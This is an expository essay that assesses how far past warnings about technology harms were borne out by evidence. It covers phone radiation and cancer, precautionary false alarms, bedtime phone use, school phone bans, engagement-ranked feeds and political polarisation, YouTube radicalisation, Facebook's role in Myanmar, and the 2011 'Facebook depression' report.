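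Laboratories in Korea and Japan then tried to repeat the American result with the same breed of rat and the same type of signal. Neither found that the exposure caused cancer, according to ARPANSA's *Korean and Japanese studies agree that radiofrequency exposure does not cause cancer* (2026). The rats absorbed 4 watts per kilogram averaged over the whole body, 50 times the international limit for the public. Microwave News' *Commentary on Japanese-Korean NTP Lite Project* (2026) quotes three critics who object that the laboratories used only one dose and too few animals, which "systematically biased the study toward null results". Using a single dose does rule out testing whether more exposure causes more tumours, but this objection is weaker when the aim is to repeat a finding at a very high dose.

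The dispute will continue. *The WHO-commissioned systematic reviews on health effects of radiofrequency radiation* (2025) argues that the 12 reviews "provide no assurance of safety". ARPANSA's *Swiss Expert Group (BERENIS): WHO-commissioned Systematic Reviews Show No Health Risks* (2026) reports that a Swiss expert group that examined the same reviews found no health risk from everyday exposure. IARC's advisers have again given radio waves high priority for a new evaluation, but Microwave News expects none before late 2027. The schedule IARC (2026) published in July lists cannabis, then lead and cadmium. In September 2026 the American health department asked people who believed that phones or Wi-Fi had harmed them to send in their stories. Such stories cannot replace a systematic review, as the bioengineer Kenneth Foster told Pappas. They would have the same defect as the early case-control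 studies and would also lack controls.

The evidence has not supported the tumour warning. Researchers have looked for the harm using several methods with different weaknesses, and in people it is absent or far smaller than Hardell's group estimated. A very small risk, or one that takes more than about 30 years to appear, remains possible.

Hardell and Redelmeier were both doctors, and neither relied mainly on impressions from his own patients, but they differed in what they could measure. Redelmeier had phone bills that showed when each call took place, and the harm he studied followed within minutes, whereas Hardell used questionnaires about the distant past to study a disease that develops over decades.

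### Are false alarms rare?

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* is often cited as proof that society errs far more by ignoring warnings than by heeding false ones. The first volume, in 2001, contained only ignored warnings. Its editors had invited industry to submit cases of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable. Hansen and Tickner looked for such cases themselves in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume in 2013. They drew on an earlier count from *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

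They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them in a handful of books and articles by critics of regulation. They counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if a government had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the risk did not exist. The published list sorts the cases as follows.

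| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precaution would create another risk | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| Accepted as a false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false positives were the 1976 US mass vaccination against swine flu, limits on food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a blight returned, which it did not. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between as compared to false negatives".

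Four false alarms out of 88 cases is 4.5 percent, but the figure depends heavily on the counting rules. It treats the 32 undecided cases as "not false". Excluding them and the 13 cases of partial or competing risks leaves 28 real risks and 4 false ones, so one in eight was false. The rule about government action matters even more. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was wrong, but it isn't on the list of false positives because no government restricted the vaccine. If all 11 unregulated alarms were also counted as false, the total would be 15 out of 43, or 35 percent. That is an upper limit for this group, because some of the 11 had substance, such as the alarm about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

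The narrower rule is defensible because the paper examines whether precaution leads to needless regulation, and an alarm that no government acts on causes none. But such an alarm can still do damage, as when fewer British parents had their children vaccinated after the MMR scare.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argues that Hansen's team called uncertain risks "real" on questionable grounds, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, or a disputed statistical link as a proven cause. Such criteria could hide any false alarms that existed. Hansen and Tickner concede that others might classify the cases differently, but think the broad result would still hold because there are 88 of them.

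The 88 cases can't give an error rate, because they are a collection of accusations, not a sample of all warnings or all regulations. The ignored warnings they are compared with come from a project that the European Environment Agency says is meant to illustrate "how damaging and costly" the neglect of precaution can be. Comparing the two lists can't show which kind of error is more common, because different people compiled them for different reasons.

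The 2013 volume counts mobile phones among the undecided cases but also gives them a chapter as a possible ignored warning. The chapter's first author was Hardell, who had produced much of the evidence for the warning. Even if the warning were completely refuted, phones might not count as a false positive, because a refuted warning that governments didn't act on is classed as an unregulated alarm. Hardell and colleagues complain that the IARC classification had no significant effect on governments. The count supports the claim that critics of regulation have found few rules that were clearly baseless, but not the broader claim that early warnings are seldom wrong.

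### Phones in bedrooms

In *Children, Adolescents, and the Media* (2013), the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents to keep internet-connected devices out of children's bedrooms. Paediatricians had long given the same advice about televisions. A phone might reduce a child's sleep because its light delayed sleepiness, because a message woke or excited the child, or because the child stayed up using it.

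Surveys soon found the expected link between device use and poor sleep. *Association Between Portable Screen-Based Media Device Access or Use and Sleep Outcomes* (Carter and colleagues, 2016) combined 20 studies of about 125,000 children. Those who used a device at bedtime had about twice the odds of sleeping too little. But some of them may have picked up a phone because they already couldn't sleep.

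Trials suggest a smaller effect. In *Effect of restricting bedtime mobile phone use on sleep, arousal, mood, and working memory* (2020), He and colleagues randomly assigned 38 students either to avoid their phones for the last half hour before bed or to carry on as usual. After four weeks, those who avoided their phones fell asleep about 12 minutes sooner and slept about 18 minutes longer. In *Altering Adolescents' Pre-Bedtime Phone Use to Achieve Better Sleep Health* (2019), Bartel, Scheeren and Gradisar asked 63 teenagers to stop using their phones an hour before bed for a week, and the teenagers slept about 20 minutes longer a night. That study compared the teenagers' sleep only with their own sleep the week before, and only about a quarter of those invited took part. Participants in both studies knew what the researchers hoped to find and reported their own sleep.

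Screen light received much of the publicity but seems to matter less than people feared. Chang and colleagues (2015) had 12 adults read for four hours before bed, from a bright tablet on some nights and a printed book on others. The tablet delayed sleep by about ten minutes, even though it exposed them to far more light than most people get from a phone.

This warning was partly right. Phones at bedtime appear to reduce sleep, but probably by less than the surveys implied, and the best trials are too small and short to show how much sleep children lose over years.

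### Tristan Harris's presentation at Google

In February 2013 Tristan Harris, a product manager at Google, sent a few colleagues slides called *A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention*. He argued that a handful of designers at a few companies decided how millions of people spent their attention. Notifications kept interrupting people, he said, and unpredictable rewards, like those of a slot machine, kept drawing them back. The slides spread to thousands of employees, and Google gave Harris a job thinking about the ethics of design. He had changed little in the products when he left at the end of 2015. Google introduced tools for limiting phone use in 2018.

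Harris worked at Google, but he based his slides on how the products were designed, not on secret data about their effects. His warning was therefore specific about how the harm would happen but vague about its size.

Kushlev, Proulx and Dunn (2016) tested the claim about notifications in *"Silence Your Phones"*. They asked 221 students to keep alerts on and their phones within reach for one week, and to silence their phones and put them away for another. The students reported more inattention during the week with alerts. These self-reports may not match how well the students concentrated.

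A larger trial measured concentration directly. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health, and subjective well-being* (2025), Castelo and colleagues recruited 467 adults and used an app to block the internet on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and use the internet on computers. A randomly chosen half started immediately, and the rest served as a comparison group while they waited. Scores on a test of sustained attention improved by about as much as they would if the participants were ten years younger.

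The trial's results call for caution because only about a quarter of the participants kept the block on for at least ten of the 14 days, and people who sign up for such a trial probably already want to use their phones less. The trial also blocked everything online at once, so it can't show whether the features that Harris criticised caused the harm or whether any pocket-sized source of news and entertainment would have had the same effect. Harris was right that smartphones distract people, and the evidence on notifications fits his account of how. His warning was only partly borne out, because nobody has yet shown how much of the distraction comes from the design choices he criticised.

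### Teachers and school phone bans

Teachers recorded their worries early. In a 2012 Pew Research Center survey of more than 2,000 American secondary school teachers, most of whom taught advanced classes, 87 percent agreed that digital technologies were creating an "easily distracted generation with short attention spans", and 64 percent thought they distracted students more than they helped them. Teachers see dozens of children every day, including those who cope well, so they have a better idea than clinicians of what is normal. But they can't easily compare their pupils with similar pupils who have no phones.

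School bans make that comparison possible. *Ill Communication* (Beland and Murphy, 2016) studied 91 English schools that banned phones at different times. Exam results rose by about 6 percent of a standard deviation after a ban, and by about 14 percent among the weakest pupils. *The impact of banning mobile phones in Swedish secondary schools* (Kessel and colleagues, 2020) repeated the analysis in Sweden and found no effect.

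The strongest evidence comes from *Removing Phones from Classrooms Improves Academic Performance* (Sungu, Choudhury and Bjerre-Nielsen, 2025), a randomised trial of nearly 17,000 students at Indian colleges. Some students had to hand in their phones before class, and the rest kept theirs. Grades were 0.086 standard deviations higher among those who handed them in, so the average student without a phone did better than about 53 percent of those with one. Weaker students gained most, as in England. Schoolchildren may respond differently, however, because the participants were young adults.

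*The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes* (Figlio and Özek, 2025) examines a phone ban in one large Florida district. The state restricted phones in class in 2023, and the district banned them for the whole school day. The economists compared schools where pupils had used phones heavily before the ban with schools where they had used them little. Suspensions rose in the first year, especially among Black pupils, as schools enforced the rule. In the second year, suspensions fell back towards their earlier level and test scores rose by roughly one percentile. Pupils also missed fewer days without an excuse, which may explain much of the gain in scores.

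Many supporters of bans also expect them to make pupils happier. *School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing, phone use, and social media use* (Goodyear and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,227 pupils at 20 English schools that restricted phones and 10 that allowed them. Wellbeing was about the same in both groups. Pupils at the restrictive schools used their phones less during school hours, but their total use was not clearly lower. Because the study compared schools at a single point in time, it can't rule out that schools with worse problems may have adopted strict rules sooner, which would hide a benefit. It also tested only the effect of school rules, and a child who has a phone all evening is still exposed to any harm it causes.

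The teachers' warning was partly right. Phones in class seem to lower grades, slightly on average and more for students who already struggle. The broader prediction, that a generation would have short attention spans, is still unresolved because the trials compare students with and without phones for a few months or years, and none has followed children who grew up without phones.

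## 2001 to 2026: recommendation algorithms, political division and Facebook in Myanmar

Outside researchers can study school phone bans by comparing schools, but recommender systems are harder to study because companies change them often and rarely let outsiders see what each user saw. Critics gave three main political warnings about these systems. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein in 2001 and the activist Eli Pariser in 2011 warned that personalised media would shut people into like-minded groups. In 2018, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci and a former YouTube engineer, Guillaume Chaslot, warned that YouTube's recommendations were leading viewers towards extremism. From 2012, people who knew Myanmar told Facebook that hatred was spreading on its platform and could end in mass violence.

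### How ranking for engagement works

Early social media feeds showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. Most feeds now rank posts by predicted engagement, or how likely the user is to react. When someone opens the app, the software collects candidate posts (about 1,500 in Twitter's case). A statistical model trained on past behaviour then estimates the chance that the user will like, share or reply to each one. The software multiplies each chance by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results for each post and shows the post with the highest total first. What the user does next becomes training data for the model.

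Twitter published much of its code in 2023, a few months before it changed its name to X. The main terms were:

score = 0.5 × (chance of a like) + 1 × (chance of a repost) + 13.5 × (chance of a reply) + other terms

Here is how two posts would score with those weights. The chances are invented.

| Post | Like | Repost | Reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 10% | 1% | 1% | 0.195 |
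| Insult to the other party | 4% | 2% | 5% | 0.715 |

The insult ranks first, although fewer than half as many people would like it, because replies had a large weight and an angry reply counted as much as a friendly one. But some other terms lowered the scores of such posts. Twitter subtracted 74 times the chance that the user would block or mute the author or ask to see fewer posts like it. If that chance were 1 percent for the insult, its score would fall to −0.025, below the photo's.

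So engagement ranking favours divisive posts only if people react to them more than they reject them, and if the company gives those reactions high weights. Facebook did so for a time. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, reported from leaked internal documents that from 2017 Facebook counted an angry-face reaction as worth five likes, and that it cut the weight to zero in 2020. (The same leak contained the company's research on teenagers.)

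The evidence on what ranking does is mixed. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranked feed with a newest-first feed. The ranking amplified emotional posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political posts it picked. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) found that political posts on X drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. If so, ranking may spread hostility mainly because it promotes political posts in general.

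A feed could instead rank posts by what users say they want to see. Milli and colleagues explored this and found that such a feed showed less anger and hostility, but possibly more posts that agreed with the user's own views, which was the problem that worried Sunstein and Pariser.

### Like-minded bubbles

In *Republic.com* (2001), Sunstein imagined readers who could filter their news so precisely that each received a "Daily Me", a phrase he took from the technologist Nicholas Negroponte. He expected these readers to hear mostly from their own side and become more extreme, because people tend to do so when they discuss an issue with others who agree. He and two colleagues later demonstrated this tendency in Colorado by having about 60 people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss topics such as climate change in like-minded groups. After the discussions, the two cities'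 groups were further apart in their views.

Sunstein described people isolating themselves by choice. Pariser argued in *The Filter Bubble* (2011) that software was now isolating them without their knowledge. He had noticed that his conservative friends' links were disappearing from his Facebook feed, apparently because he clicked on them less often. He also asked two friends to search Google for "BP" after the company's 2010 oil spill. One got news and the other got information for investors.

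Two friends' search results cannot show how isolated people are in general. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2011), in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline*, measured this with an isolation index:

isolation = (conservative share of the audience at the sites conservatives visit) − (conservative share of the audience at the sites liberals visit)

The index is 0 if both groups visit the same sites and 100 if they never overlap. It was 7.5 for online news, 16.8 for people's workmates and 24.3 for their families. Americans in 2009 were thus more likely to share a news site with people of opposing politics than to have them in their family.

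Those figures date from before ranked feeds became dominant. In 2015 three Facebook researchers, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, studied 10 million American users who stated their politics on their profiles. Ranking reduced the share of news from the opposing side by less than a tenth, and the users' choice of friends mattered more. The researchers were studying their employer's product, and people who state their politics on a profile are not typical users.

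Academics who worked with Meta during the 2020 American election had better data. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, found that the median user received about half of the content they saw from like-minded sources and about 15 percent from the other side. Most users were not in a bubble, but a substantial minority came close, with about one in five receiving more than three-quarters from like-minded sources. González-Bailón and colleagues (2023) looked only at political news and found much stronger segregation, including a large set of sources with an almost entirely conservative audience.

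### The experiments of 2020

The same collaboration tested whether changing the feed would change people's views. In one experiment, Guess and colleagues gave a random selection of Facebook and Instagram users a newest-first feed for three months, while others kept the ranked feed. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. Those with the newest-first feed spent less time on the apps and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes and their feelings about the other party did not detectably change.

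To test the bubble directly, Nyhan's group showed about 23,000 Facebook users roughly a third less content from like-minded sources, also for three months. The users saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language, but none of the eight measures of their attitudes changed.

These large randomised trials are strong evidence against the idea that a feed full of agreement quickly makes people more extreme. They have three weaknesses. Three months with a different feed may not undo years of habit in middle-aged people. The trials changed each person's feed but not their friends, the television they watched or the country they lived in. Meta's emergency measures around the election also altered its normal ranking, as Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in 2024, so the comparison group was not using the usual algorithm for the whole period.

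The trials also tested only the effect of turning the algorithm off. Nearly all participants had used a ranked feed for years. If that feed had already changed their opinions or led them to follow new accounts, switching to a newest-first feed would not necessarily reverse those changes.

### Turning X's algorithm on

In 2023 X let users choose between a ranked feed and a newest-first feed, so researchers could test the effects of switching in either direction without the company's help. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, recruited active American users and paid them to use a randomly assigned feed. After seven weeks, 4,965 people completed the final survey. About three-quarters had started on the ranked feed, which was X's default.

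Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on political attitudes, as on Facebook, but turning it on made them more conservative. Among the roughly 1,200 people who had started with the newest-first feed, those who switched to the ranked one scored 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on an index of policy and news questions than those who stayed (plausible range 0.04 to 0.21). This means the average person who switched was more conservative on these questions than about 55 percent of those who stayed. People who switched were, for instance, 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Hostility towards the other party did not change in either direction.

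Gauthier and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people followed new accounts. The ranked feed contained more posts by political activists than the newest-first feed, and less than half as many from news organisations. People who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists, and those accounts would have stayed in their feeds even if they had switched back. That could explain why turning an algorithm off has so little effect. But people who had been using the newest-first feed had chosen it over the default, and they may respond differently from other users. The study also covered only one platform during one summer, under an owner with strong political preferences.

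Piccardi and colleagues changed the content of the feed instead of switching the algorithm on or off. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds. A language model flagged political posts that showed at least four of eight signs of hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. For a week, the extension pushed flagged posts far down some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's. One of the researchers said they removed nothing, according to Northeastern Global News.

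Participants rated their feelings about the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made them 2.1 degrees warmer than the comparison group, and seeing more made them 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers calculate that Americans' feelings had taken about three years to cool by that much. The effect is small, and the plausible range for the warming, 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, only just excludes zero. Nobody knows whether it would last. People also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling when the extension hid hostile posts, but not in the survey after the experiment. The change had no significant effect on how long they spent on X, which suggests that a company might lose little by demoting such posts.

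These two experiments give new reason to suspect that ranking affects politics, which the 2020 results had seemed to rule out. But they do not restore the case for the filter bubble, which would have hidden conservative posts from Democrats. X's algorithm instead raised the conservative share of the political posts Democrats saw from 5.4 to 9.3 percent. It did promote activists from the user's own side most strongly, which is the one finding that fits Pariser's theory.

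Pariser's warning did not prove right for the typical user, because software hides far less of the opposing side's views than he feared. Sunstein's proved partly right, because some people do get nearly all their political news from their own side, though largely by choice. It is still unknown whether twenty years of this has made them more extreme, because no experiment has lasted longer than a few months.

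### YouTube and radicalisation

In 2016 Tufekci was watching videos of Donald Trump's rallies for her research when YouTube began to recommend and play white supremacist videos and Holocaust denial. She tried other subjects and found a similar pattern. Videos about jogging, for example, led to videos about ultramarathons. In *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer* (2018), a newspaper article, she suggested that the software had learned that people keep watching if each video is more extreme than the last.

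Chaslot worked on YouTube's recommendations until 2013 and knew that the company tuned them to increase viewing time. After he left, he wrote a program that started from a search and repeatedly followed the recommended videos. The Guardian analysed the videos the program had collected before the 2016 election and found 551 that favoured Trump and 92 that favoured Hillary Clinton. This evidence came from public pages rather than Chaslot's inside knowledge. The program had no viewing history, so its results did not show what YouTube recommended to regular viewers.

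Both claimed that people watched extreme videos because YouTube recommended them. Counting the extreme videos people watch can't test that claim, because viewers might have looked for those videos anyway. Counting extreme recommendations can't test it either, because viewers might ignore them.

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2021) used the browsing records of about 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. It found that far-right videos had a small, devoted audience that often arrived from other websites or from searches, and that the videos people watched did not become more extreme during long sessions. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2020) gave Tufekci more support. It analysed more than 72 million comments and found that many people who commented on far-right videos had earlier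 commented only on milder channels. This shows that people moved towards more extreme channels, but the cause cannot be determined from the comments.

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020, including what YouTube recommended to them. 0.6 percent of the participants accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on extremist channels. Most of these viewers already subscribed to such channels or had followed links from elsewhere, and they had scored high on measures of racial and gender resentment two years earlier.

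A later experiment, *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024), estimated what people would have watched if they had only followed recommendations. Bots first watched the same videos as real users, so that YouTube would treat them alike. Some bots then kept copying the user, while others followed only YouTube's recommendations. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *The YouTube Algorithm Isn't Radicalizing People*, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan content than the users did, and the gap was wider for heavy viewers of partisan videos. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside the video lost their partisan slant within about 30 videos.

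A bot picks recommendations by a fixed rule, but a person might choose the most inflammatory video on the list every time. Averages could also hide a few people whom recommendations did push towards extremes. Even so, the result would be unlikely if the system pushed most viewers that way.

### What YouTube changed in 2019

In January 2019, less than a year after Tufekci's article, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, such as those promoting fake miracle cures or a flat Earth. In December it reported that Americans were spending 70 percent less time watching recommended videos of this kind from channels they did not subscribe to. Hosseinmardi and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to the period since these changes.

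That evidence fits two explanations. Tufekci and Chaslot may have been wrong from the start, or they may have been right and YouTube fixed the problem partly because of critics like them. Researchers can't rerun the 2018 algorithm, and nobody outside the company recorded what it recommended to a large sample of real users. The browsing records from 2016 to 2019 favour the first explanation, but they show only what people watched. YouTube's figure of 70 percent favours the second, because changing recommendations could not have cut borderline viewing so much unless they had caused a good deal of it. But borderline viewing includes watching flat-Earth videos, which is far from becoming an extremist.

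According to a 2016 internal Facebook presentation quoted in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020), 64 percent of the people who joined extremist groups on Facebook did so through its recommendation tools. Some of them would have found the groups anyway, but Facebook's internal records still provided a measure that outsiders did not have for YouTube.

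The evidence does not support the claim that YouTube's recommendations have radicalised viewers since 2019, and whether they did so earlier is still unresolved. This assessment could change if YouTube released its old recommendation logs.

### What people told Facebook about Myanmar

In 2012 only about 1 percent of people in Myanmar used the internet. Then the government opened the telephone market, the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2, and phone companies let customers use Facebook without paying for data. By 2018 Facebook had 18 million active users there, and many of them used no other site. These figures come from Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018). The country had just left decades of military rule, and in 2012 violence between Buddhists and the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in the western state of Rakhine, had killed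 scores of people.

Local activists began warning Facebook that year. The list below draws on the Reuters investigation, the activists' own account (*Facebook and the Rohingya Crisis*, 2022) and a report by Wired.

| Date | Who gave the warning | Who received it | What they warned of |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 and October 2013 | Htaike Htaike Aung, co-founder of a Myanmar digital rights group | Facebook policy directors at two conferences | Hate speech and false rumours were becoming a serious problem |
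| November 2013 | Aela Callan, a documentary film-maker studying at Stanford | Elliott Schrage, Facebook's head of communications and public policy | Online hatred and the violence that might follow |
| March 2014 to March 2015 | Matt Schissler, a researcher | Staff in calls and messages, then more than a dozen at headquarters | Fake accounts were spreading hatred; genocide was possible |
| May 2015 | David Madden, founder of a technology hub in Yangon | About a dozen staff at headquarters, and others by video | Facebook could play the part that radio played in the Rwandan genocide |
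| September 2017 | Victoire Rio, of the same hub | Facebook, by email | Messages on Facebook Messenger could set off violence across the country |

These people all knew Myanmar or had studied the hatred there, though not all were from the country, and most brought examples. Schissler's group showed the company a page whose title included the words "genocide all of the Muslims". Amnesty International (2025) records warnings to Facebook staff in every year from 2013 to 2017. But the American ambassador, Derek Mitchell, told Devex that he never managed to get a meeting with the company.

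They also had a small-scale example of what they feared. In July 2014 a false rumour that a Muslim man had raped a Buddhist woman spread on Facebook and elsewhere, and two people died in the riots that followed in Mandalay. The government asked a consultant to contact Facebook. He failed at first, and the government briefly blocked the site.

### What the company did

Schrage referred Callan to Facebook's project for expanding internet access and to a team that, according to the activists, worked mainly on bullying. That team helped translate the tool for reporting abusive posts into Burmese. Facebook also translated its rules and paid for videos about good behaviour online. The activists objected that the hatred came from organised groups with political aims, not from naive users who needed to be taught how to behave.

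The translated tool was of little use because hardly anyone at Facebook could read the reports. The company had one Burmese-speaking reviewer in 2014 and about four in 2015, when it had 7.3 million active users in the country, about 1.8 million per reviewer. A former worker at its contractor in Manila told Reuters that reviewers there simply noted that they did not know the language. In one case, activists complained for six weeks about a post that called an aid worker a traitor. Facebook had rejected the report because the user had reported the photograph, not the comment above it.

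Facebook's translation software also failed. In 2018 it turned a Burmese post that used a slur for Muslims and called for all of them to be killed into "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar".

In August 2017, after attacks on police posts by Rohingya militants, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson. About 700,000 Rohingya fled. Rio's email in September was about chain messages warning of coming attacks. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said that the company's systems had detected the messages. Six Myanmar groups replied, "We believe your system, in this case, was us," and Zuckerberg apologised.

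### What the two inquiries of 2018 concluded

The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar found grounds to investigate senior generals for genocide. Its summary report devotes one paragraph to social media and calls its role "significant". It describes Facebook as a useful instrument for people spreading hate and the company's response as "slow and ineffective". But it also says that the extent to which Facebook posts led to real violence "must be independently and thoroughly examined". Five months earlier, according to Time, the mission's chairman had told reporters that social media had played a "determining role". People often quote that remark as the mission's finding, but the written report makes a weaker claim.

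The mission reported a post to Facebook four times for calling for the death of a human rights worker, and each time Facebook replied that the post broke no rule, according to a passage quoted by The Intercept (2018). Facebook removed the post weeks later, after the mission found a contact inside the company, but at least 16 copies were still circulating months afterwards.

Facebook paid the consultancy BSR to carry out the other inquiry. BSR interviewed about 60 people in and around Myanmar, as well as Facebook employees. Its *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) acknowledges that local groups had raised concerns since 2012. It reports that Facebook had become a useful platform for people trying to incite violence, but that the relationship between posts and offline harm was "not fully understood". It also warns against overestimating Facebook's part, because the state and the army bore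 the main responsibility.

When Facebook published the assessment, Warofka (2018) wrote for the company in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough" to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence. Newspapers treated this as a confession. But the assessment itself focuses mostly on the future and hardly examines what Facebook did during the atrocities, as Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) objects. Neither inquiry measured how much violence the platform caused.

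### Moderation and ranking in Myanmar

Facebook could have contributed to the violence by leaving up posts that broke its own rules, or by using its ranking to show those posts to more people. The evidence that moderation failed is very strong. It includes the number of reviewers, the rejected reports, and more than 1,000 hateful posts that Reuters and researchers at Berkeley found still online in August 2018. Most of the local people BSR interviewed thought the rules were largely adequate and wanted Facebook to enforce them. Facebook's own figures also suggest that its lack of effort was part of the problem. In late 2017, it found 13 percent of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar before users reported it. A year later, when it had hired 99 Burmese-speaking reviewers, the share was 63 percent.

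The case against ranking is plausible but much weaker. The activists argue in *Facebook and the Rohingya Crisis* that Facebook's algorithms amplified dangerous posts because they provoked strong reactions, which fits how engagement ranking works. Their best figure is that publishers of disinformation got more than 90 percent of their views from Facebook's algorithm, but it comes from the publishers themselves and describes 2022, five years after the massacres. Nobody has published a comparison of what users in Myanmar saw in 2017 with what a newest-first feed would have shown them.

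Some of the hatred could spread without a ranking algorithm. Chain messages on Messenger spread because people forwarded them. The nationalist movement Ma Ba Tha had hundreds of thousands of members, and the army's commander posted to his own followers. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) examines 43 Facebook pages to trace the military's role in spreading hatred. A newest-first feed would have delivered such posts to everyone who followed those accounts.

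Studies of Rwanda and Germany show how researchers could measure Facebook's effect on violence in Myanmar. Madden had compared Facebook to Rwandan radio. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) used the fact that hills blocked the radio signal in some Rwandan villages to estimate that the broadcasts accounted for about 10 percent of participation in the genocide. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2021) found that when hostility to refugees rose on German social media, attacks on refugees rose more in places where more people used Facebook, but this difference was smaller where the internet had failed. Both natural experiments suggest that media can add to violence that has other causes. The same is probably true of Myanmar, where the army would have had the means and the motive without Facebook.

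The warning that people would use Facebook to incite hatred of Muslims, and that the company could not stop them, proved right. The warning that this would contribute to mass killing is probably right too, but the question has not been settled because nobody has carried out the examination that the UN mission requested. Hate speech remains on the platform. Human Rights Myanmar (2026) monitored three services for the year to July 2026 and found 612 posts that met its standard for serious hate speech, 232 of them on Facebook.

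### Local knowledge and general theories

Sunstein, Pariser and Tufekci described a process that might affect anyone who used a personalised service. Researchers needed thousands of volunteers and sometimes the company's cooperation to test it, and the effects they found were small. The people who warned about Myanmar named the victims, the groups spreading the hatred and the weakness that let them do it. Facebook could have checked the main point by counting its Burmese-speaking reviewers. The warning would have been just as sound if Facebook had never used an algorithm to rank posts.

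That doesn't prove local warnings are usually right. Facebook operated in more than 150 countries, and activists in some of them must have predicted violence that never came. Nobody has counted those cases, and people remember Myanmar because the violence did happen there.

In this case, though, Facebook could have afforded to act on a warning that turned out to be wrong. Reviewers at its contractor's office in Kuala Lumpur earned about $850 to $1,000 a month, so 100 of them would have cost at most $1.2 million a year in wages. Even if only one such warning in 50 had been right, hiring 100 reviewers for each of the 50 countries would have cost about $60 million a year in wages, or 0.4 percent of Facebook's 2017 profit of $15.9 billion.

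## 2009 to 2026: social media and the mental health of teenagers

Around 2009, newspapers began to link Facebook with depression in teenage girls. In March 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics warned doctors and parents about "Facebook depression". A simple count, like the number of Facebook's reviewers for Myanmar, could not show whether social media was making teenagers depressed.

### The 2011 report and its references

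In *The Impact of Social Media on Children, Adolescents, and Families* (2011), O'Keeffe and Clarke-Pearson defined Facebook depression as depression that develops when children and teenagers "spend a great deal of time on social media sites" and then show the classic symptoms. They suggested that the "intensity of the online world" might trigger it in some young people, but did not say how many teenagers it would affect. The warning filled one paragraph of a five-page report that also listed benefits of social media, such as keeping in touch with friends and finding other people with the same illness.

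Only two of that paragraph's six references were journal papers. The others were a science news site, an article in the Daily Telegraph, a story in a student newspaper and a page on the consumer trends website TrendHunter. According to Hauk's *AAP Releases Clinical Report on the Impact of Social Media* (2012), a summary for family doctors, the academy described no literature search and used no system for rating evidence.

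One of the two journal papers was by Joanne Davila, a psychologist at Stony Brook University in New York. Davila (2011) responded that neither it nor a related paper of hers, which the press had linked to the subject, contained data on Facebook. Her team had interviewed 83 girls at about age 13 and again a year later about their romantic experiences and how much they discussed problems with friends. Girls who discussed problems more had more depressive symptoms. When a reporter asked how the finding might apply to social networks, Davila and a colleague speculated. The Telegraph presented the speculation as a finding, and other outlets copied it. Davila emailed as many of the writers as she could to correct the mistake, without success. The academy cited both her paper and the Telegraph article about it, so a single speculation appeared as two pieces of evidence.

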